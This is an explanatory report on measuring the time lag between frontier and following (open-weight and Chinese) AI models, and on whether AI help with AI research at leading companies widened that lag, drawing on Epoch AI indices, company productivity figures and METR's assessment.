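# Whether the lag between leading and following AI models widened as AI began to help build AI

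## The question, and how a lag between AI models is measured

The lag between AI models is the time by which one group of developers trails the best models released. Researchers usually estimate it by giving leading and following models the same tests and finding how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current scores. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If that help is large and stays mostly with the leaders, the lag should widen, so researchers can also use the lag to look for the effect of AI on AI development.

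The argument for expecting the lag to widen starts with the company that has the best model using it for AI research. The research goes faster, so the company's next model arrives sooner or is better. That model is also a better research assistant, so the one after it comes faster still. This loop is called compounding, by analogy with interest that earns interest. A rival with a weaker model gets less help. Both companies speed up, but the leader gains more speed with each model, so the rival should fall further behind.

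*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, emphasises how many copies of an AI a company can run. Running a model takes compute, meaning chips and time on them, and the leading companies have far more of it than their competitors. They can therefore use more copies of the best AIs for their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. The essay describes the gains at the time as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and predicts that this will change within a few years.

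The argument that AI help widens the lag depends on leaders getting more of that help than followers. A follower can often pay for access to a leader's released model and have it write code too, and if everyone gets the same boost, there is no reason for anyone to fall further behind. But a leader also has its unreleased model and the chips to run a great many copies. Followers, in turn, learn from leaders by reimplementing their methods and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This tends to narrow the lag. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for a widening lag, but measurement is needed to tell whether one appeared.

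### Who leads and who follows

The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date, and a follower is any developer or model behind it. Unreleased models don't count towards the frontier, which is a problem for this question because a leader's own researchers may already be using one.

Most measurements concern two groups of followers, open-weight models and models from Chinese developers. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes open-weight releases as those in which the developer makes these parameters public, so that anyone with the hardware can download and run the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. The Chinese group includes both open-weight and closed models.

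The groups overlap heavily. Epoch AI, in a comparison of Chinese and American models, observes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American models at the frontier are closed. But "nearly all" leaves room for exceptions on both sides, as some examples from Epoch AI's data show:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) |
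| Chinese | Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek), Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), GLM-5 (Z.ai) |

Companies also switch between open and closed releases. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights. Alibaba has lately leaned towards closed releases, and so has Meta, whose chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024. These decisions can change a lag without any company getting better or worse at building models. If the Chinese developer with the best open-weight model closed its next one, the open-weight lag would be longer than it would otherwise have been, but the Chinese lag would be unaffected.

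gpt-oss counts as an open-weight follower, but OpenAI, a leading company, made it with whatever AI assistance its researchers had at the time. The open-weight lag therefore reflects both what followers can build and what leaders choose to release. The Chinese group is a better test of compounding in this respect, but Chinese developers have much less compute, and a shortage of chips can hold a developer back even without compounding.

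### Time lag and point gap

In an invented example, the frontier score on a test rises by exactly one point a month. The frontier is now at 112, and the best follower is at 106. The point gap is the difference between their scores on the same day, here six points. The time lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current score, here six months. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the point gap is the vertical distance between the two lines and the time lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI describes them this way in its October 2025 comparison of open-weight and closed models.

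When the frontier advances in a straight line, the point gap equals the frontier's speed multiplied by the time lag, so each number gives the other. If the leader doubles its speed to two points a month and keeps that up for at least six months, a follower that is still six months behind will then be twelve points behind, up from six. Its point gap has doubled, but its time lag hasn't changed. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. A follower that ends up nine points behind the faster frontier is four and a half months back, so its point gap has grown by half while its time lag has shrunk by a quarter.

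A faster frontier is plausible. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the frontier ECI score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). That rate is faster than the one for models without reasoning.

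The time lag is usually a better measure than the point gap for comparisons across several years and many tests. Ten points on an exam cannot be compared with ten points on an index. Many tests also have a maximum score, so once the leader scores 98 out of 100, a follower that keeps improving will close the point gap however far behind it is in other respects. The time lag depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale does not change it.

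The time lag is slow to reflect compounding, however. A follower six months behind is still covering ground that the leader covered six months ago, at the leader's old speed. If the leader accelerates today, the point gap starts to reflect this with the leader's next release, but the time lag reflects it only later. If the time lag stays steady behind an accelerating leader, the follower must have accelerated too, some months after the leader.

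### Why a lag moves like a saw

The straight line doesn't show that models are released one at a time. Between releases, a follower's best score stays the same, so its time lag grows by a day each day. When it releases a better model, the lag drops at once. Plotted over a few years, the lag forms a sawtooth pattern.

If a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches the frontier of four months earlier, its lag is four months on release day, grows to ten months just before the next release, and then falls back to four. The average over all days is seven months. Someone could therefore make the same follower look close behind or far behind by choosing which day to measure.

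Published figures measure the lag at different points on the sawtooth. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026, on GitHub) computes one lag for each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, measured at its release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match a score the frontier had already reached. Both measure the lag at the bottom of each tooth, where it is shortest, and the resulting figures don't change later. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models instead averages daily readings over about five months. For the invented follower, a release-day lag of four months and a daily average of about seven months (over a long enough window) would both be correct.

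The average lag is the most useful measure for a trend because it doesn't depend on whether the analyst looked just before or just after a release. It also reflects how often the follower releases models, which release-day lags miss. If the invented follower began to release a model every three months, each still four months behind on arrival, its release-day lag would stay at four months, but its average lag would fall from seven months to five and a half. The average would fall because someone using the best follower model available on a given day would typically be less far behind.

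In its October 2025 comparison, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance over score levels, giving each point on the scale equal weight, whereas the May 2026 comparison gives each day equal weight. A long wait that ends in a small improvement raises the daily average a lot but barely changes the average over points. The difference between the two figures may therefore partly reflect the change in method.

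### Two ways to date a match

One more choice affects the measured lag. A leading model often holds the frontier for months. When a follower equals its score, the frontier was at that score for the whole period, so the analyst has to choose whether to measure the lag from the start of the period or the end.

Suppose a leader releases model A, which scores 110, on 1 January and model B, which scores 116, on 1 May. On 1 July, a follower releases a model that also scores 110. The follower is six months behind if we count from the release of model A, which it equalled, but two months behind if we count from the release of model B, when the frontier moved past 110. We call these methods release dating and overtaking dating, respectively.

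yaroslavvb uses release dating and writes it as a formula: the gap is D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary (that is, closed) model reached the same score or a higher one. Epoch AI uses overtaking dating for Chinese models. For each day it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the leading American model was last the same or worse.

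The two dating methods can disagree about whether a follower is behind at all. If the follower had matched model A on 1 March, while A was still the best model anywhere, release dating would have put it two months behind. Overtaking dating would have shown no lag until model B came out in May, when the lag would have started to grow.

With exact scores such ties would be rare. A follower that scored 112, between A and B, would be two months behind on 1 July by either method, because both count from 1 May. But the scores are estimates that contain error, so analysts often treat close scores as equal, and the measured lag can depend heavily on how close they must be. In its comparison of Chinese and American models, Epoch AI treats scores within one ECI point of each other as the same. If the invented follower scored 109.5 instead of 110, then with no tolerance it would not match model A, and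 it would be six months behind by either method. Under overtaking dating, that half point of measurement error would add four months to the lag. A tolerance of one point would bring the lag under overtaking dating back to two months.

Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison handles error with a more elaborate method, the bootstrap. It draws new sets of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, with replacement, and re-estimates every model's score on each set. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. This rule is generous so that a follower counts as behind only where the data clearly show it. Epoch AI reports that the lag would be longer under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher original estimate.

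Either dating method can show a trend if it is used throughout. However, when leaders replace their models more often, each model leads for less time, which can shorten the lag measured from release. If model A had led for two months instead of four, a follower that equalled it two months after it was overtaken would be four months behind by release dating rather than six. The lag would have fallen because the leaders released more often, even though the follower still took two months after the overtaking to equal model A.

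### What counts as widening, narrowing and no change

A lag has widened if the same group of followers has a longer average time lag in a later period than in an earlier one, and the difference is larger than the error in the estimates. It has narrowed if the average is shorter by more than that error. Both periods must be measured on the same test, with the same dating and the same rule for a match. A smaller difference counts as no change, but many real differences will be too small to detect, because a group of followers may improve on its best score only a few times a year. Each period also has to include several of these improvements, since the lag grows between them and drops when one arrives. One release unusually close to the frontier doesn't show that the lag has narrowed, because the next may be a long time coming.

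By this standard, a larger point gap with an unchanged time lag counts as no change. The larger gap is still worth recording because it means that the frontier sped up and the followers sped up after it. A leader with better research assistants might well cause this if the benefits leaked to followers. The simple argument from compounding implies the stronger claim that the time lag itself should lengthen, and keep lengthening, once AI assistance becomes a substantial part of the leaders' research.

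## When AI began to help build AI, and how much it helped

Compounding could have begun to widen the lag only once AI was speeding up the leaders' work, so when that speedup began matters as much as how large it was. By the leading companies' own accounts, it began in 2025 for coding and in 2026 for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's use of AI changed in stages. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their files. In 2025 they began to use coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs themselves, and by mid-2026 they were handing agents hours of work at a time.

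The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day likewise stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026.

### What the companies count

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures on how much of their work AI does, but they count different things.

| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Share of new code that AI writes | 25% (October 2024), 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (April 2026) |
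| Anthropic | Share of merged lines of code that Claude, its AI model, wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work in its research organisation | Below 1 day (before June 2026) | 3.1 days (mid-August 2026) |

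Google's figures come from its executives' public statements and cover new code across the whole company, much of it unrelated to building AI models. Anthropic's figure is Claude's share of the merged code that the company's products and systems run on. The company calls this measure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include some generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

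The share of work that Claude "leads" is more relevant to the question because it concerns AI research and development specifically. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated Slack messages and other internal records of work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, more than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Roughly two-thirds was at AL3, which means a person still directed Claude closely.

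The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months partly reflects where the scale sets the cutoff for AL4. A task that needed slightly too much direction for AL4 in February added nothing to that month's figure, but it counted in full in August if it then needed just little enough to qualify. The amount of human effort saved could therefore have grown much more gradually than the index did.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, stated that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.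 Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning.

### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

How much AI speeds up engineers depends on both the share of the code it writes and the share of their time that writing code takes. If engineers did nothing but write code, an AI that instantly wrote 80% of it would make them five times as fast. But an engineer who spends 30% of her time writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and checking results, would still need 76% of her former time, so she would be about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all of her code, she would be only 1.4 times as fast.

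This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the pace of the whole. Anthropic reports that it reached this limit when human review of code became a bottleneck. Later figures from the company also suggest that human input limits the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, compared with 10% the previous autumn.

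The extra code may also be less valuable than the code that engineers wrote before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, it wrote more than six times as many per day as the engineer merged in 2024, so most of its code was additional rather than a replacement for what the engineer would have typed. Anthropic believes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

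Some of the additional work is useful but would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have assigned an engineer to the job, so Anthropic's research did not necessarily advance by four years, or even by what one engineer would contribute in four years.

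The share of code written by AI can also leave out help that matters. OpenAI describes agents as especially good at troubleshooting the systems researchers use to run experiments. Several of its teams used to hold sessions where researchers could bring broken experiments, and attendance fell in 2026. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, the company's compute had also grown a lot, which by itself would allow more experiments.

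### What experiments and surveys found

A more direct way to measure speed is to randomly assign whether developers may use AI on each task and compare how long the tasks take. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, did this with open-source developers. In its early 2025 study, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference or slowed developers down.

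METR thinks AI had probably sped up developers by late 2025, and that the later study may greatly understate the speedup. Developers who gain a lot from AI have good reason to avoid an experiment that sometimes forbids it, or to leave out the tasks where they would most miss it. The developers and tasks that remain are likely to be those AI helps least, so the later results can't establish how much faster developers became. The early result still shows that capable coding tools didn't automatically make experienced developers faster in early 2025.

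Surveys avoid this selection problem but depend on people's judgement of their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about "speed" (the difference in how long tasks take) and "value" (how much more useful work they get done). If AI lets someone build a tool in ten minutes instead of a day, the gain in speed is large, but the gain in value may be small if she wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI.

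Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR's respondents, whose estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude ten-minute tools they would not otherwise have built. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

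Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure more strongly. Its best estimate, held with low confidence, is that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's employees work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, also criticized the company's surveys and recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options.

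By October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. The rise probably does show that the newer models help more, but if research had really sped up twelvefold, the models should have been improving far faster than they were.

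### How much faster the models improved

The lag depends on how fast each company's models improve. Productivity can rise a great deal without the models improving in proportion, because research also needs compute and people still have to choose good ideas.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall factor above two plausible. The following month, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's testing and risks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential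 RSI in 2027*.

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

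The estimate relies heavily on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also simply have sped up more than its rivals, which would matter for the lag, but the comparison is too uncertain to establish that.

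METR cautions that the index may overstate or understate progress. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* explains that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. But the index may understate the future pace if AI takes over more of the research.

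METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is below the factor of 2 that Anthropic said it had not yet reached, but the baselines differ. Anthropic compares its research with the same research without AI, while METR compares it with an earlier period in which the staff already had some AI help. METR's figures therefore imply a total effect larger than 1.8 times.

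Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figures deserve more weight than a staff poll because people outside the company examined the underlying data, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

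When METR added unreleased models, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card. thezvi concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise hadn't changed. A comparison of released models may therefore show less acceleration than METR found.

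A speed-up of this size would not necessarily keep AI progress accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for progress to keep accelerating when a company adds no more staff or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%. At that rate, 16 more points would make research about four times as productive, but that would still not be enough to sustain the acceleration, because further improvements become harder to find.

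The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, so if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is lower. The authors also see evidence that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. Their estimate and METR's assessment together suggest that by late 2026 AI was helping at least one leader substantially, but that continued acceleration still depended on more people and compute.

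### Whether the followers had help too

AI can widen the lag only to the extent that it helps leaders more than followers. For example, if AI doubles the leaders' pace and raises the followers' pace by 60%, the leaders' pace rises by only 25% relative to the followers'.

AI certainly helped the leading developers build their own open-weight models. Google's figures for AI-written code cover the whole company, which also makes Gemma, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after coding agents had come into use.

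Other developers could use tools that the leaders sell. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and the people in METR's experiments were open-source developers outside the leading companies. Anthropic also cites figures from GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software. Developers there recorded about one billion code changes in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. Anthropic links this increase to AI, and it is far too large for a few AI companies to account for.

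The company figures above don't cover any Chinese developers, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI has sped up work at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. It is reasonable to assume that these companies have had coding help since 2025, from models somewhat weaker than the leaders' best, because they build models that write code and their engineers can use those models without anyone else's permission.

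Even so, the leaders keep the advantage of their unreleased models and the many copies they can run. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. OpenAI pays only the cost of running the models, whereas a follower using the same service would have to pay customer prices.

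Some of the leaders' advantage may consist of methods that others could copy. In a reply to METR, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publication could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. This concern makes sense only if rivals could use at least some of the redacted material without having Anthropic's best model.

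### Three periods for comparing the lag

For the measurements of the lag, it is useful to divide the years from 2023 to 2026 into three periods.

AI did little to help build AI in 2023 and 2024. By October 2024 it was writing a quarter of Google's new code, but Anthropic's engineers were merging no more code per day than before. AI assistance is therefore unlikely to have caused any widening of the lag in these years.

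Coding agents spread during 2025, and AI wrote a quickly growing share of the code at Google and Anthropic. The effect on speed was probably small at first, since METR found that AI slowed experienced developers early in the year. Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October, though METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

AI helped substantially with research in 2026. Agents began to work more hours than people did at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in the summer. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and METR judged that AI caused most of a roughly twofold acceleration.

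The boundaries are approximate and mark when the work took place, which is before the resulting models reached the public. A model released in January 2026 was largely the product of work in 2025, so lags measured in early 2026 are mainly evidence about the effect of coding help. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that all three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. Much of what AI contributed to research in 2026 therefore could not yet have affected the lag between released models.

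## Broad capability indices: Epoch AI's estimates from 2023 to 2026

Few tests can measure the lag over the whole period from 2023 to 2026. Tests that separated the models of 2023 are now too easy, and most of those models would have scored near zero on a test that separates the best models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI has used it for several estimates of the lag and publishes the scores behind them, so readers can compare one period with another.

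### How the index joins different tests

The ECI relies on the same idea that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark, as a share of the maximum, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

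A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit models' actual scores.

Two models run on different tests can still be compared, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. Suppose model X was run on an easy test and a medium one, and model Y on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how X compares with Y, and their other scores then show how the easy test compares with the hard one. A model run only on the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as a model run only on the easy one.

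The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or its unit. The predicted scores would be the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by ten, or if they were all doubled and every slope halved. Two models therefore serve as fixed points, as freezing and boiling water do for Celsius. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is set at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

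New results for one model can also change the scores of others. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of its R1 model scored 139.6 in Epoch AI's October 2025 edition and 142.2 in the May 2026 edition, although the model hadn't changed. OpenAI's o3 also rose by about three points between those editions, so the gap between the two models barely changed. Measurements of a lag should therefore use scores from a single edition.

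Some of the benchmark results come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It can't fully correct for developers who tune their models to public benchmarks. Developers of open-weight models seem to do this more, since their models tend to do worse on private tests, so the index probably understates how far open-weight models lag.

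### The published estimates

Epoch AI's first report on the question, published in 2024 before the index, compared models on individual benchmarks and put open models about a year behind closed ones. In Epoch AI's benchmark data from around the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 29 on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

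The later estimates all use the index:

| Followers | Period | Average time lag | Average point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 |
| Chinese | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | not given |
| Open-weight | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 |

The three months in the first row is rounded from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 months, which had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The interval for the point gap was 0 to 14. The lag varied widely around this average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but a few months later Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

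Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The four-month minimum is hard to reconcile with the method Epoch AI describes, which measures the lag from when the frontier passed the follower's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 when it came out on 20 January 2025. In Epoch AI's scores from about the same time, o1 had 142.3 and the previous leader, o1-mini, had 136.4. The frontier therefore passed R1's score when o1 came out, 34 days before R1, so the lag by this method was about one month.

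Counting instead from the release of o1-mini, the last leading model that R1 beat, gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the calculation counted this way, it would make Chinese models look further behind than overtaking dating does. Part of the difference between the seven-month lag for Chinese models and the three-month lag for open-weight models may therefore come from the method. Another part comes from American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1-405B, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

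Epoch AI published another open-weight estimate in October 2026, of six to seven months, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

### How the four-month estimate works

Epoch AI's May 2026 figure of four months is the average of the lags it calculated for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day being measured.

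Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to decide what is "significantly better". The comparison is paired: it compares the follower's and leader's scores within each random redraw of the benchmark results, because much of the error is shared. For example, if a redraw raises all recent models by five points, the gap between any two of them stays the same.

The May table suggests that the shared error is large. It gives GPT-5 an interval of 146.4 to 157.6, even though GPT-5's score is one of the fixed points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has one of 155.1 to 165.4. The last two intervals overlap by about four points, but that is not a reason to think the two models might well be equally good.

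An open-weight model counts as level if it wins at least 5% of the redraws, so it could lose 940 out of 1,000 and still qualify. The four-month average is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher original score, the average lag rose to six months.

The average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, supports the longer figure. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, or about 15 according to an earlier one. At those rates, gaining 8 points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months. The best single guess for early 2026 is therefore six months or slightly more.

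Kimi K2.6 is an example of how much a model's lag can depend on the rule for deciding when it has matched another. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the May edition. GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader that day, scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher. The gap grew to nearly 8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

For the time lag, the models to look at are older. GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October 2025, had about 150.3 points in the editions before and after May. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, had 153.5. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out, 153 days before Kimi K2.6 did. With exact scores the lag is five months under both release dating and overtaking dating. The results diverge once close scores count as equal:

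| Scores that count as equal | Release dating | Overtaking dating |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores only | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Within 1.5 points | 6.4 months | 5.0 months |
| Within 2 points | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |

Under release dating, a looser rule lengthens the lag because Kimi K2.6 then matches older and weaker models, and the count starts earlier. It matches GPT-5 Pro at 1.5 points and the original GPT-5 at 2 points. The lag shortens under overtaking dating, where a looser rule lets Kimi K2.6 match newer and stronger models. At 2 points it matches Gemini 3 Pro, which GPT-5.2 Pro overtook on 11 December, so the count starts later. Epoch AI's May calculation uses overtaking dating, so its generous rule makes the lag shorter.

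### Whether the lag grew

Epoch AI describes the four-month lag of early 2026 as slightly more than the three months it found before, but this doesn't establish that the lag widened. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two estimates average the lag in different ways. The earlier average also covers almost three years, including the long wait for an open-weight match to GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the lag in 2025 was shorter or longer than in 2026.

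A fairer comparison applies one rule to one edition of the data, here Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which gives scores and release dates up to 13 August. These are the models, starting with DeepSeek-V2, that set a record for open-weight models, Chinese models or both. Each model's lag is the time from the release of the first higher-scoring frontier model to its own release.

| Release | Model | Record for | Score | First frontier model above it | Lag in months |
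|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | both | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | both | 125.3 | GPT-4 | 14.8 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | open-weight | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | both | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | open-weight | 131.0 | o1-mini | 3.0 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | both | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 |
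| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | both | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | both | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | both | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | both | 145.0 | o3 | 5.5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | both | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | both | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | both | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
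| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Chinese | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Chinese | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | both | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Chinese | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | both | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max are counted here as Chinese models but not as open-weight models, because Epoch AI's tables don't state whether their weights are open. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights on 27 July, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Measured to the planned release of its weights, Kimi K3 was 4.7 months behind as an open-weight model.

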